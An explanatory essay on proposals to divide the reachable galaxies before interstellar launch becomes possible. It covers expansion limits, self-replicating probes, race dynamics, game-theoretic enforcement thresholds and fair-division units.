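# Dividing the reachable galaxies in advance to prevent a race to launch

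## The reachable universe and the proposal to divide it

An advance division of space is an agreement, made before anyone can reach other stars, on who may use which galaxies or star systems. A few writers, most of them concerned with the long-term consequences of artificial intelligence, have proposed such an agreement between states, individuals or groups that share a moral outlook. Each party would hold a claim, meaning a right to a particular galaxy or star system, or to a fraction of the whole.

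Nearly all the matter and energy that people or their successors could ever use lies outside the solar system, and nobody owns it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating it but contains no scheme for sharing it. If a country or company learns to build small automated craft that can settle other star systems, and settled systems are hard to take from their holders, whoever launches first might permanently keep most of these resources. Parties who expect this have a reason to launch early, perhaps before they know what they want to do out there. Dividing the resources beforehand is meant to remove that reason.

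### How much is in reach

Space is expanding, so distant galaxies are receding from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. On the standard cosmological model, the expansion is speeding up because of dark energy, an unexplained property of empty space. In the long run, distances will double about every 12 billion years. A craft travelling to a remote galaxy must therefore cross a gap that grows during the journey. It can still reach a galaxy that starts close enough, but beyond a certain distance not even light can get there. The expansion does not separate us from our immediate neighbours, the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, because gravity holds the group together.

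In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated the boundary of the reachable universe. Measured on today's scale, light that set out at the Big Bang could travel 62.9 billion light-years given unlimited time, and it has already covered 46.4 billion. The remaining 16.5 billion light-years is the farthest that any signal leaving Earth now can travel. Ord estimates that a sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. Those galaxies make up less than 5% of the galaxies in the currently observable universe.

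That figure is an upper limit, because probes will travel slower than light. A probe that holds a constant fraction of light speed can reach the same fraction of the distance, so the volume within reach scales with the cube of its speed. At a tenth of light speed, only a thousandth of the matter is within reach. Expansion gradually slows anything that coasts, so holding a constant speed would require continuous thrust or stops along the way to accelerate again. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) makes the more pessimistic assumption that probes accelerate only at launch and then coast. It also counts only bright galaxies, so its galaxy density is less than half of Ord's. The table compares its results with those from Ord's cube rule at the same speeds.

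| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Coasting probe: distance | Coasting probe: galaxies in reach | Constant speed: distance | Constant speed: galaxies in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 8.3 billion light-years | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 13.2 billion light-years | 10 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.1 billion | 16.3 billion light-years | 19 billion |

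Anyone drafting a division today would not know the number of reachable galaxies to within a factor of about a hundred.

The cosmology could also change. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of almost 50 million galaxies, which suggest that the acceleration of the universe's expansion is weakening. The survey team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that a separate 20-year survey also ended with results that do not quite fit the standard model. For a division, the direction of the error matters more than its size. Ord notes that as long as expansion keeps accelerating, even at a less than exponential rate, only a finite number of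 galaxies can ever be reached. If the acceleration eventually stopped but expansion continued, that limit would disappear. Fading dark energy would therefore tend to bring more galaxies within reach, unless it faded so far that the universe collapsed, which Schilling treats as a remote possibility.

### The cost of waiting

Each year of delay puts roughly three more galaxies permanently out of reach, because the radius of the reachable sphere shrinks by about one light-year. That amounts to thousands of stars every second, but only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable total each year.

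Ord thinks the share is what matters for most purposes. Waiting a million years forfeits about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. These proportions are nearly the same for any travel speed above 2% of light speed. After some 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be left. Ord considers a year's delay worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving to launch, or the quality of what settlers do in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion.

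By this arithmetic, spending a thousand years negotiating a division would put about 0.00002% of the resources out of reach. Someone who cares about absolute totals may still object to losing 3,000 galaxies, but cosmic expansion alone seems too weak a reason to hurry a launch. If there is a reason to hurry, it is that someone else might launch first. Two planners who distrust each other may feel unable to wait a year, although either could wait a very long time if it had no rivals. The proposals therefore deal mainly with rivalry and only briefly with astronomy.

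### Probes that build more probes

This is pressing only if a galaxy can be settled without sending a fleet to every star. Researchers assume it can be, with far fewer resources, by using self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes. Such a probe lands on an asteroid or planet, builds industry from local material, and makes copies of itself, much as an acorn uses soil and sunlight to grow into a tree that drops more acorns.

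Armstrong and Sandberg estimated how hard it would be to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. In their scenario, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining of the next, so the work grows exponentially and finishes in about 31 years. The swarm then powers fixed launchers, which fire probes straight at each target galaxy, with spares in case of collisions with dust (two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds, forty at 99% of light speed). An arriving probe builds its own collectors and sends copies to the stars around it. Two or three generations of copying would reach nearly every star in the galaxy. The version of the launch that needs the most energy uses about six hours of the Sun's output.

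The six-hour figure depends heavily on one guess, that the self-copying payload weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tons as an upper bound, from a detailed 1980 design, and with that payload the same launch takes 11,400 years. They describe their method as exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build. The second is much harder to judge. Even 11,400 years is short compared with the tens of billions of years the whole process will take, and a less ambitious launcher could send far fewer probes and rely on them to make the rest by copying themselves.

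A short burst of launches from one place could decide the fate of a very large region, which matters for a division because latecomers might have no slow, star-by-star expansion during which to object. Launches would also be hard to reverse. A recall message sent one year after a probe that left at 99% of light speed would take 99 years to catch up with it. If the message were sent after a century, it would take 9,900 years.

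### News that takes millions of years

Distance also rules out most of the ways people on Earth hold each other to agreements. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so sending a question there and getting an answer would take about five million years, many times longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the difficulty of enforcing agreements between galaxies with a bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Each promises to spend some of his resources on something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his side of the bargain for roughly two million years before he finds out, and Andy's other trading partners may have to wait even longer. Similarly, if an aggressor seizes an occupied galaxy, its neighbours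 may not learn of it for millions of years, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than spend resources on an expedition.

Earth could always stay in contact with settlers in Andromeda, because it belongs to the Local Group. But Ord calculates that a traveller moving at light speed can go no more than 8.2 billion light-years and still get a report home. About 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance. In the other reachable galaxies, close to nine-tenths of the total, nobody on Earth could ever find out whether the settlers had respected the agreed shares. An advance division that relied on detecting and punishing violations from Earth would therefore be unenforceable across most of its territory. Either the parties must have reasons to comply before launch, or the means of enforcement must travel with the probes.

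### Why people now talk in decades

In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence would become available "over the next few millennia". On that timetable, people today could leave an agreement about galaxies to a later civilisation.

The argument for a shorter timetable comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They claim that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, which would force a quick succession of decisions that are hard to reverse. The challenges they list include races to grab resources beyond Earth, new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy. They expect something like a century's progress in a decade even if AI systems never rapidly improve their own software, computing power stops growing and gains in algorithmic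 efficiency slow down, provided that AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers.

Knowing that research will speed up is not enough to predict when anyone could launch an interstellar probe. Nobody knows how many centuries of progress at the ordinary rate separate present rocketry from a craft that can cross to another star and rebuild an industrial base there, and factories and mines take time to build however good the designs are. But the galaxies have to be divided before anyone can launch such a probe, and ideally before anyone can tell who will be able to. Even a modest chance of launches within a few decades is therefore enough reason to consider the question now.

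### Who has proposed a division

In 2022 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published a profile of space governance as a problem to work on, written by Fin Moorhouse and revised since. The profile lists how to "allocate property in advance" among the promising things to settle early, because delaying risky moves in space may need more international agreement than anyone can get. It also gives a reason for optimism about very distant resources. Any one nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to exist in the far future, so governments should discount far-off gains steeply and may give them up for little in return. Moorhouse concedes that it is not obvious this holds in practice. At the time of writing, he thought that fewer than five people were researching space governance with the long-term future in mind.

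Later proposals added detail about timing. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests "if… then" agreements on space resources, including those outside the solar system, which would take effect only once a trigger occurs, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a Forethought piece about the world after artificial general intelligence, argues for signing early because some bargains benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, as with insuring a house before lightning strikes it. *Carving up the future* (2026) discusses the treaty by which Spain and Portugal partitioned the Americas, without maps, within 15 months of Columbus's return.

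The most developed version of the proposal so far is in AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and the world later assigns property rights in space. In August 2026, Forethought developed one line of the scenario's space supplement into a proposal that every probe carry an enforcing AI.

The writers on this subject form a small circle. Moorhouse wrote the 2022 profile and co-wrote the 2025 paper, Forethought published much of what followed, and the AI Futures Project files its own space plan under "Speculative Analysis". Agreement among several of them is therefore weak evidence that their ideas are right.

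## Why launching first could pay, and when a division removes the reason

The case for an advance division rests on four premises: the first party whose probe reaches a star system gains control of it, that control lasts, rivals who launch later cannot make up the lost time, and hurrying causes losses. If hurrying caused no losses, a race would only decide who got what, and a division would be just another way of deciding that.

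### Holding a system after arrival

The Outer Space Treaty gives no rights to whoever lands first, so control here means physical control. A small probe has to build industry before it can control a star system, and a rival probe that lands on another asteroid a year later could build its own. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, estimates that a settler needs about 40 years to bring a new system's resources into use. To gain control, a settler would therefore probably have to arrive well before its rivals, perhaps by decades.

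Several writers expect that once the industry exists, holding a system will be much easier than conquering it, a situation called defence dominance. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) made the main case for this by imagining a war between two civilisations with equal technology, one filling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda.

Lasers powered by a whole galaxy of stars could focus about 10<sup>35</sup> watts on a small target, enough to break up Earth within a few thousandths of a second, without warning. But the attackers would be aiming with a picture 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but would almost always miss habitats that change course at random. Projectiles launched at near light speed can steer towards a moving target as they close in. However, at 90% of light speed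 they would give the defenders up to 250,000 years' warning, and a slight nudge from a laser is enough to make a projectile miss. Invading ships would have to brake, probably for thousands of years, with their exhaust pointing at the defenders, which would make surprise difficult. Millidge concludes that an attacker would use more resources in the war than it could hope to gain from the conquered galaxy.

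Sandberg treats settled systems as safe for a different reason. A civilisation that can turn matter into energy could burn its resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a net loss. This deters only invaders who want the resources. Millidge likewise makes an exception for attackers driven by ideology.

The argument is weakest where a race would begin. Millidge, who is not a physicist and warns of possible errors, assumes that both sides have already invented everything useful, and that the defenders have spread out and are expecting an attack. A young settlement has done none of this, and a first strike could destroy it with little effort. Between neighbouring solar systems, where targeting information is years old rather than millions of years old, Millidge gives the defender only a small advantage. Near Earth, the attacker may have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive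 Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, spacecraft mobility and tracking all favour attackers there and make conflict more likely. So control of a galaxy may well last, but every probe has to start near Earth, where assets are hardest to protect.

Defence dominance, meaning that a galaxy is easier to hold than to conquer, rewards launching first but can also make a division stable. In an 80,000 Hours talk on Millidge's essay, Rob Wiblin argues that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a settlement phase of a few million years would fix the shares more or less permanently. If two parties agreed on shares and each settled only its own, neither would gain by attacking afterwards. The agreement would have to survive the settlement phase, after which the difficulty of conquest would largely protect each party's share. But a party that settled someone else's galaxy could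 hold on to that too, which is why some writers want enforcement to travel with the probes.

### Whether a later launch can overtake

Over long distances a head start counts for less than one might expect, because a later probe may be faster. By Sandberg's calculation, waiting *d* years in order to travel at speed *v*<sub>2</sub> instead of *v*<sub>1</sub> gets a probe there sooner if

*d* < *L* (1/*v*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*v*<sub>2</sub>),

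where *L* is the distance in light-years and the speeds are fractions of light speed. At close to light speed over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is only 4.4 light-years away. A rival leaving a year after a probe that travels at half light speed would have to fly 13% faster to catch it. A one-year lead is therefore worth a lot for the nearest stars and almost nothing for remote galaxies, where nearly all the resources are.

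This favours patience only while technology is still improving. Sandberg finds that once it has matured, the group with more resources wins, because it can send the same probes to the same destinations as its rival and use the extra energy to make them faster. The weaker group might concentrate on a few targets, but a stronger rival that noticed would do the same. The stronger side can therefore wait for mature technology, whereas the weaker side, which would lose the later race, is tempted to launch early and in secret. A division has to offer the weaker side more than it could expect from a secret launch and give the stronger side a reason not to wait and take nearly everything.

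Dust and radiation set a practical limit on how fast probes can travel. Once both sides' probes reach that speed, using more energy no longer makes them arrive earlier. The outcome then depends on whose probe happens to fail, and Sandberg compares the probes to lottery tickets.

A group can lose even a clear early lead. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light-years away at 83% of light speed and takes 240 years. Its rival, limited to 55% of light speed, would need 361 years to fly there directly. If the rival instead settles nearby stars, gathers energy there and then races to the target, it can arrive after 214 years. This works if it spends more than about 7 years but less than 40 gathering energy. Sandberg considers the leader's direct flight a major strategic mistake, because the leader could have taken the nearby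 stars itself.

A head start is hardest to overcome for nearby stars, which also supply the energy for going further. An agreement that divided up remote galaxies but left the nearest stars open would therefore preserve much of the reason to race.

### Hanson's model of a wasteful race

The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models how unrestrained competition would affect settlers' behaviour. In the model, probes called seeds land at oases, such as stars, where they grow colonies and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land at an oasis gets it, because he finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against seeds travelling at a large fraction of light speed.

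A colony that has grown for a time *s* has resources *R*(*s*) to spend on seeds, after paying for its launch facility. Suppose each seed costs *C* and only one in *A* survives the flight. Where the target oases are all still empty, the colony will on average found

*G* = *R*(*s*) / (*C* × *A*)

new colonies. Waiting longer increases *R* but delays the next generation. Faster or tougher seeds cost more.

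Suppose that *G* is greater than 1 at the front of the expansion, so that settlers there more than replace themselves. Some of them could trade a little of that growth for speed by leaving sooner or flying further before they land. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This would continue until *G* fell to 1 and there was no growth left to trade. At that stable front, a colony may launch an enormous number of seeds, but on average only one survives to found another colony, and everything else the colony produced has gone into keeping pace with the front.

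This outcome can arise in the model even if nobody wants it, because settlers with other priorities fall behind and only those who behave this way remain at the front. Those who fall behind mostly hurry to catch up, so they skip slow projects and leave many resources unused.

In the two cases where Hanson could determine when colonists launch, they wait to send out seeds until growth at home has begun to slow. While their economy is still growing quickly, they do better to stay and build more seeds. Competition for the frontier therefore does not necessarily lead to the earliest possible launch.

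When Hanson announced the paper, he said the wasteful result applies "without enforceable property rights" in unsettled systems. The result also requires settlers with varied aims and enough time for selection to work. Hanson later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Dividing the galaxies in advance would be an attempt at that coordination, but someone would have to be able to enforce the division on the frontier.

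Sandberg doubts that the waste would be large in any case. Hanson's settlers hop short distances over many generations, which gives selection time to act, but probes aimed directly at other galaxies might need only a few generations. Higher speed is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the resources within reach grow with the cube of distance. Settlers could give each probe a hundred million times as much energy by harvesting a region only about 460 times as wide. Sandberg thinks that spending vast resources on probes makes sense only if the journey is so dangerous that most will be lost, or if competitors have reached the speed limit and are sending more probes for a small chance of winning. But the second condition might hold in a race.

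Forethought also considers the scale of the waste very unclear, and warns that in the worst case a race would favour "locust" value systems, which want only to acquire and consume. A race would not necessarily favour them, because settlers with better aims could race just as hard and build what they wanted afterwards. The extra instructions would add almost nothing to a probe's mass, though the settlers would need considerable self-control to stop racing when the time came.

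A race may do more harm by rushing decisions about resources than by using extra fuel. Sandberg argues that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. This argument relies on the theory that computation will take far less energy as the universe cools. Even if that theory is wrong, parties who race have less time to find out what the resources are good for or to agree on rules, and settlers who have lost contact with each other cannot agree on rules later.

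### The race as a game

A simple game shows why two parties might race even if both would prefer to wait. Suppose the resources they can reach are worth 100 in total. If both wait, they get 50 each. If one races alone, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both race, haste and conflict destroy 40, leaving 30 each. I invented these numbers to illustrate the four premises.

Each party does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 90 instead of 50 if the other waits, and 30 instead of 10 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 30, although both would have got 50 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual goodwill does not solve it, and neither does a bare promise to wait, because a promise does not change what each party gains by racing.

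Now add a division that gives each party 50, and let *p* be the probability that enforcement works. When it works, a racer gets its 50 less 10 for the cost of haste, and a party that waited keeps its full 50. When it fails, the payoffs are the same as before. Racing against a party that waits then yields

90(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 90 − 50*p*.

Waiting yields 50, so it is at least as good as racing once *p* reaches 0.8. Against a party that races, waiting yields 10 + 40*p* and racing yields 30 + 10*p*, so waiting is at least as good once *p* reaches two-thirds.

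| One party's choice | The other's choice | Payoff without a division | Payoff with a division | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.75 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Race | Wait | 90 | 90 − 50*p* | 65 | 52.5 | 45 |
| Wait | Race | 10 | 10 + 40*p* | 30 | 40 | 46 |
| Race | Race | 30 | 30 + 10*p* | 35 | 37.5 | 39 |

When *p* is below two-thirds, the division doesn't change what each party should do. Above 0.8, each party does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Between these values, each party's best choice is the opposite of the other's. At *p* = 0.75, for example, a party that expects its rival to wait does slightly better by racing, while one that expects its rival to race does better by waiting and relying on enforcement. There are therefore two stable outcomes, each with one party racing and the other waiting.

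This middle range is dangerous because a half-trusted agreement could replace the race to launch with a contest to look determined to launch. Each party wants to be the only one that races, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will launch no matter what, for example by building launchers early or making a public commitment it cannot easily drop. If both do this, both race. If neither can predict what the other will do, the game also has an equilibrium in which each chooses at random. At *p* = 0.75, each then races half the time, and both race a quarter of the time.

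Each party acts on its own estimate of *p*, so one doubter is enough to break the agreement. Suppose one party puts *p* at 0.9 and the other at 0.7. The party at 0.7 expects its more trusting rival to wait, so it races, expecting 55 instead of 50.

The thresholds also depend heavily on what a violator loses. If the loss is *h* instead of 10, then once *p* reaches 40/(40 + *h*), waiting is at least as good as launching against a party that waits. Raising the loss to 40, for instance by taking away part of the violator's own claim, lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. If a violator loses nothing, even 99% reliable enforcement does not deter it, because a failed attempt still leaves it with its full share. So a division that merely returns everyone to their agreed shares is a poor deterrent unless haste itself causes a large loss. Sandberg doubts that racing would waste much. If he is right,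 a race would leave more of the universe's resources intact, but this kind of enforcement would deter less.

Unequal shares would make enforcement harder. Suppose the division is 70 to 30, but either party could still take 90 by racing alone. The party with 70 would wait once *p* reaches two-thirds, but the party with 30 would wait only once *p* reaches about 0.86. When the parties are equally able to race, an equal split keeps the higher of the two thresholds as low as possible. If one party is much stronger, equal shares may instead give that party the higher threshold, and a shift in power after signing could change which party has more reason to race.

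### Reasons to hurry that a claim does not remove

In the game, each party cares only about the size of its own share. A party that wants half the galaxies therefore has no need to race for them if a division already assures it of half.

A division can also reduce the fear of exclusion, as long as each party can reach its share. This fear already exists in Earth orbit. *Freedom in outer space at risk*, from the peace research institute Project Ploughshares, warns that a few states able to intercept rocket launches could deny others access to space. The Space Review describes documents about a Russian–Chinese plan for weapons against Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. One Chinese presentation called the network a "space blockade" and proposed cheap ways of destroying satellites faster than SpaceX could replace them. A country with such fears would want guaranteed access to launches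 as well as a share of the galaxies, because its share would be little reassurance if another country controlled the way out of the solar system.

Other people may want to leave Earth because they think it is unsafe. Millidge argues that anything on a predictable orbit is an easy target for a distant civilisation, and wants people to move into the space between the stars as fast as possible. A secure claim would not protect people who stayed on predictable orbits. Wiblin thinks the chance of such an attack in the next thousand years is very low, and that backup settlements on random orbits around the Sun would help. A division could permit such refuges without letting them count as claims. But it could not bind aliens, so anyone who expected alien competitors would still have a reason to send probes before the aliens arrived.

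The hardest motive to satisfy is a refusal to let certain others settle at all. Forethought lists harms that one rogue star system might inflict on everyone, including the destruction of the universe's present physical state, if physics allows it, and the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale. Someone who expects this from a rival will not be content with half of everything, because the rival would still hold the other half. In the game, a party that counts each unit in its rival's hands as a loss equal to a unit of its own waits only if *p* is at least 0.89. If it counts the rival's holdings ten times as heavily as its own, *p* must be at least 0.98. Such a party might accept rules on what settlers may do with their shares, but a larger share for itself would help only by making the rival's smaller.

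### A contest that may end in the solar system

Both parties in the game can reach the galaxies, but Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, thinks one party may well have won before the competition gets that far. In Stone's account, parties first compete for Earth's resources, using advanced AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins, they compete for the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm, a set of solar collectors around the Sun like the one in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario. They compete for the galaxy only if nobody wins that contest either. Stone roughly estimates that the contest on Earth determines about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%, with almost nothing left for the race to other stars.

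Starting first could matter a lot in the solar system, because such a swarm grows exponentially. In Stone's model, the collecting area grows about eightyfold in four years, so a rival starting then would need $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. The owner of the larger swarm could then use its energy to stop other parties' probes from leaving. Similarly, MacAskill worries in *How to make the future better* that one country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by seizing unowned resources in the solar system, for example to increase its energy a billionfold. Stone's example assumes that the rival does nothing for four years, but a state with the same technology would probably start much sooner unless the leader managed to hide what it was building.

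*Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)*, a Forethought podcast episode from November 2026, discusses how such a lead might begin. Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. The early advantages Parrack and Davidson consider include scarce orbital slots, more chances to test and improve designs, experience with robots in space, and the use of material already there. They also ask whether the country could lock its rivals out of space, and whether dominance there could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that last capability but hold back from using it.

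Launching first is easier than locking others out. Rivals could jam or hack the satellites enforcing a blockade, attack them with lasers from the ground, or strike launch sites. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that the constellation of space-based interceptors planned for the US missile-defence programme would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. It would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars at the outset, and satellites would need regular replacement as they fell out of orbit. The paper judges that effective countermeasures are within easy reach of Russia and China. These estimates apply to missile defence with near-term technology, so they do not rule out a blockade by a country with a far larger space industry. But they suggest that a lead in launch capacity would not by itself give a country control of access to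 space.

If one side did gain such control, the other would have little to bargain with. Stone doubts that a weaker superpower could credibly threaten mutual destruction to obtain half the galaxy, since carrying out the threat would also destroy itself. The two sides would therefore have to reach an agreement while each can still offer or withhold something the other needs.

Forethought's researchers think that these issues could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. They discuss a scenario in which China pulls ahead in industry on Earth while the United States leads in space. If neither government could tell which lead would prove decisive, each would have a reason to make a deal in case the other's did, and a share of distant galaxies could be part of that deal. But the bargain would also have to cover launch access and the Sun's energy.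 Otherwise, the two countries would still have a reason to race for them, and the winner could later decide whether to honour the other's claims to galaxies.

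## What is divided, in what units and by what procedure

An advance division is an agreement that names its parties, states which resources it covers, and assigns all of those resources to holders by a rule that the parties adopt before anyone can reach the resources. Each party also promises not to interfere with the others' claims. The rule can be as simple as "half each" or "we draw lots", as long as launching early does not change what a party is entitled to.

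A launch moratorium settles when probes may leave but not where they may go, so rivals can spend the waiting period preparing for its end. It could still complement a division of the galaxies. For example, Forethought's plan to put an AI on every probe to enforce rules might mean delaying launches while people decide what those rules should be, and parties with secure claims would find that delay easier to accept.

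Under common ownership, everyone has a say over each use and no owner has the right to exclude the others. The owners then have to keep making decisions together, which settlers millions of light-years apart cannot do. A first-come rule with limits, such as a cap of a thousand galaxies for each launching state, still lets whoever goes first take the best thousand.

A promise to share later income makes the prize for winning the race smaller but leaves the winner in control. 80,000 Hours warns that if parties had to share everything, they would have little reason to reach the resources, and suggests rules for distributing unusually large windfalls instead. Such rules could work for asteroid mines or solar power, but not for most galaxies, because their settlers could never send anything home.

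### Half of what?

Parties who agree to take half each still have to decide how to measure a half. The table lists five possible units and the problems each could cause.

| Unit | If the maps are wrong | If the physics is wrong | If access turns out differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named galaxies | A holder may get a dwarf galaxy instead of a giant | A galaxy may hold far more or less usable energy than expected | Slow probes or alien settlers can wipe out a whole claim |
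| Regions of sky | Some regions may hold more matter than others | Errors partly average out over many galaxies | Every region loses its far end |
| Fractions of the total | All claims grow or shrink together | All claims grow or shrink together | All claims shrink together |
| Usable energy | Parties have to measure again and swap territory | A new power source changes which objects count | Stars may burn out before probes arrive |
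| Computation | Parties have to measure again and swap territory | Patient holders may get far more from the same matter | Stars may burn out before probes arrive |

Galaxies vary too much for a simple count to be fair. Gravity has also gathered many of them into clusters, and a cluster can contain as much matter as a thousand Milky Ways, according to *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018). Like the Local Group, a cluster stays together as space expands, so its settlers could keep pooling their resources. A thousand galaxies in one cluster may therefore be worth more than a thousand scattered ones.

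Dividing the sky into slices that widen outwards from Earth would cover galaxies that nobody has discovered yet. Large slices would contain similar amounts of matter over billions of light-years, but unequal amounts close to Earth. Andromeda would fall into one slice, and a slice facing the centre of the Milky Way would contain far more stars than one facing away from it. Stars would also drift across the borders as they orbit that centre.

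The alternative is to divide by distance. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply to the AI Futures Project's scenario, suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to some later competition or civic process. The first shell contains very roughly ten million stars, out of at least 10<sup>21</sup> within reach. Allocating it would settle who gets the nearest stars, where a head start is hardest to overcome, and leave almost all the reachable stars unallocated.

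Fractions are the most reliable unit when little is known about the galaxies, since 1% of the total is still 1% if the number of galaxies turns out to be a hundred times smaller. But a probe needs a destination, so someone has to convert the fractions into specific places before the first launch, which reopens every dispute about maps and measurement.

The same reply measures a galaxy's worth by its negentropy, roughly its capacity to do useful work, because that capacity ultimately provides computing power and years of life. How much of it can be used depends on technology. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns less than 1% of the hydrogen's mass into energy. Converting matter completely into energy would yield over a hundred times as much, and would make a burnt-out star about as valuable as a bright one of the same mass.

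*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) assumes that information processing and storage are good measures of the potential to create value. Someone who wants to live on a rocky planet, or to leave a beautiful nebula as it is, would disagree. If computation takes less energy in a colder universe, as Sandberg argues, a holder who waits can get much more of it from the same matter. Giving everyone equal amounts of computation would then mean giving less matter to those who wait.

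A sensible design might define shares as fractions of all reachable matter, fix a formula for converting them into places, and keep a reserve for holders whose places turn out badly. Even this design would rely on present-day concepts, and *Carving up the future* warns that early agreements could rest on "broken ontologies", meaning categories that turn out not to fit the world.

### What a distant galaxy is worth

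Two parties can agree on how much matter a galaxy contains but value it differently, because one of them may want to stay in touch with it. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many messages a new colony and its home galaxy could exchange, one after another, before cosmic expansion cut them off. They could exchange roughly 2,770 if the colony were in the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, about 6 million light-years away, and about 70 if it were 230 million light-years away.

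If settlers spread outwards at a fraction *v* of light speed, the share of their final territory that can exchange at least *n* messages with home is

1 / (1 + *vn*)<sup>3</sup>.

At half light speed, 30% of the territory can send a message home and 12.5% can also get a reply, but less than 0.5% can exchange ten messages.

Olson borrows Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It would still want distant resources, because they could help it plan better and build stronger defences, but a colony that could never signal home would be worth nothing to it. At near light speed, seven-eighths of the territory would be worthless to it. Someone who wants good lives to exist, wherever they are, would have no reason to value that territory less. Olson compares this attitude to caring about distant descendants one will never meet.

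The AI researcher Thomas Kwa guesses that if distant galaxies were ever auctioned, an average one would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. The upper figure is the value of all the world's assets, about $500 trillion, divided by the 20 billion Milky Ways' worth of matter within reach. The lower figure is 1% of that. Kwa expects that if the galaxies sold for less, whoever was in power later would declare the auction unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the owners' probes.

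Within that range, a galaxy's price depends on who is bidding. Some people would pay almost as much for a galaxy 10 billion light-years away as for one 5 million light-years away. Others would pay more for the nearer one, and people who want a traditional human life might want neither. If many buyers care about keeping in touch, near galaxies become more expensive and remote ones cheaper.

Kwa is unsure of the estimate, which assumes that today's investments will keep their share of the world's wealth through enormous changes. Others doubt that they will. The bounds are also poor measures of what galaxies are worth to anyone, because the upper one measures what buyers own and the lower one is a forecast about whether later governments would respect the sale.

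### Fairness and how to achieve it

The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus introduced the first formal model of fair division in 1948. In the model, people divide a cake whose parts they value differently. Let *V*<sub>i</sub>(*X*) be the value that claimant *i* puts on a piece *X*, on a scale where the whole cake is worth 1, and let *X*<sub>i</sub> be the piece that *i* receives. With *n* equally entitled claimants, a division is

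- proportional if everyone gets at least 1/*n* by their own measure, so *V*<sub>i</sub>(*X*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ 1/*n* for every *i*;
- envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's piece, so *V*<sub>i</sub>(*X*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ *V*<sub>i</sub>(*X*<sub>j</sub>) for every *i* and *j*.

*Between proportionnality and envy-freeness* (2025) notes that every envy-free division of a cake is also proportional. The *n* pieces are worth 1 in total to each claimant, so if you value no piece above your own, yours must be worth at least 1/*n* to you. With three or more claimants, a proportional division can still cause envy. For example, if there are three, you could value your own piece at exactly a third and someone else's at half.

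Both definitions assume that claimants care only about what they could do with a piece themselves, so neither covers a party that objects to its rival settling at all.

*Fair Division with Subjective Divisibility* (2023) explains that a cake can always be divided in a way that meets both criteria, but that sometimes no division of indivisible goods meets either. If two parties both insist on having the whole of Andromeda, one of them won't get it. Researchers therefore often use a weaker criterion, under which any envy must disappear once a single item is removed from the other party's share. One galaxy hardly matters among billions of similar ones, but the criterion is much less reassuring if the item removed is the nearest galaxy.

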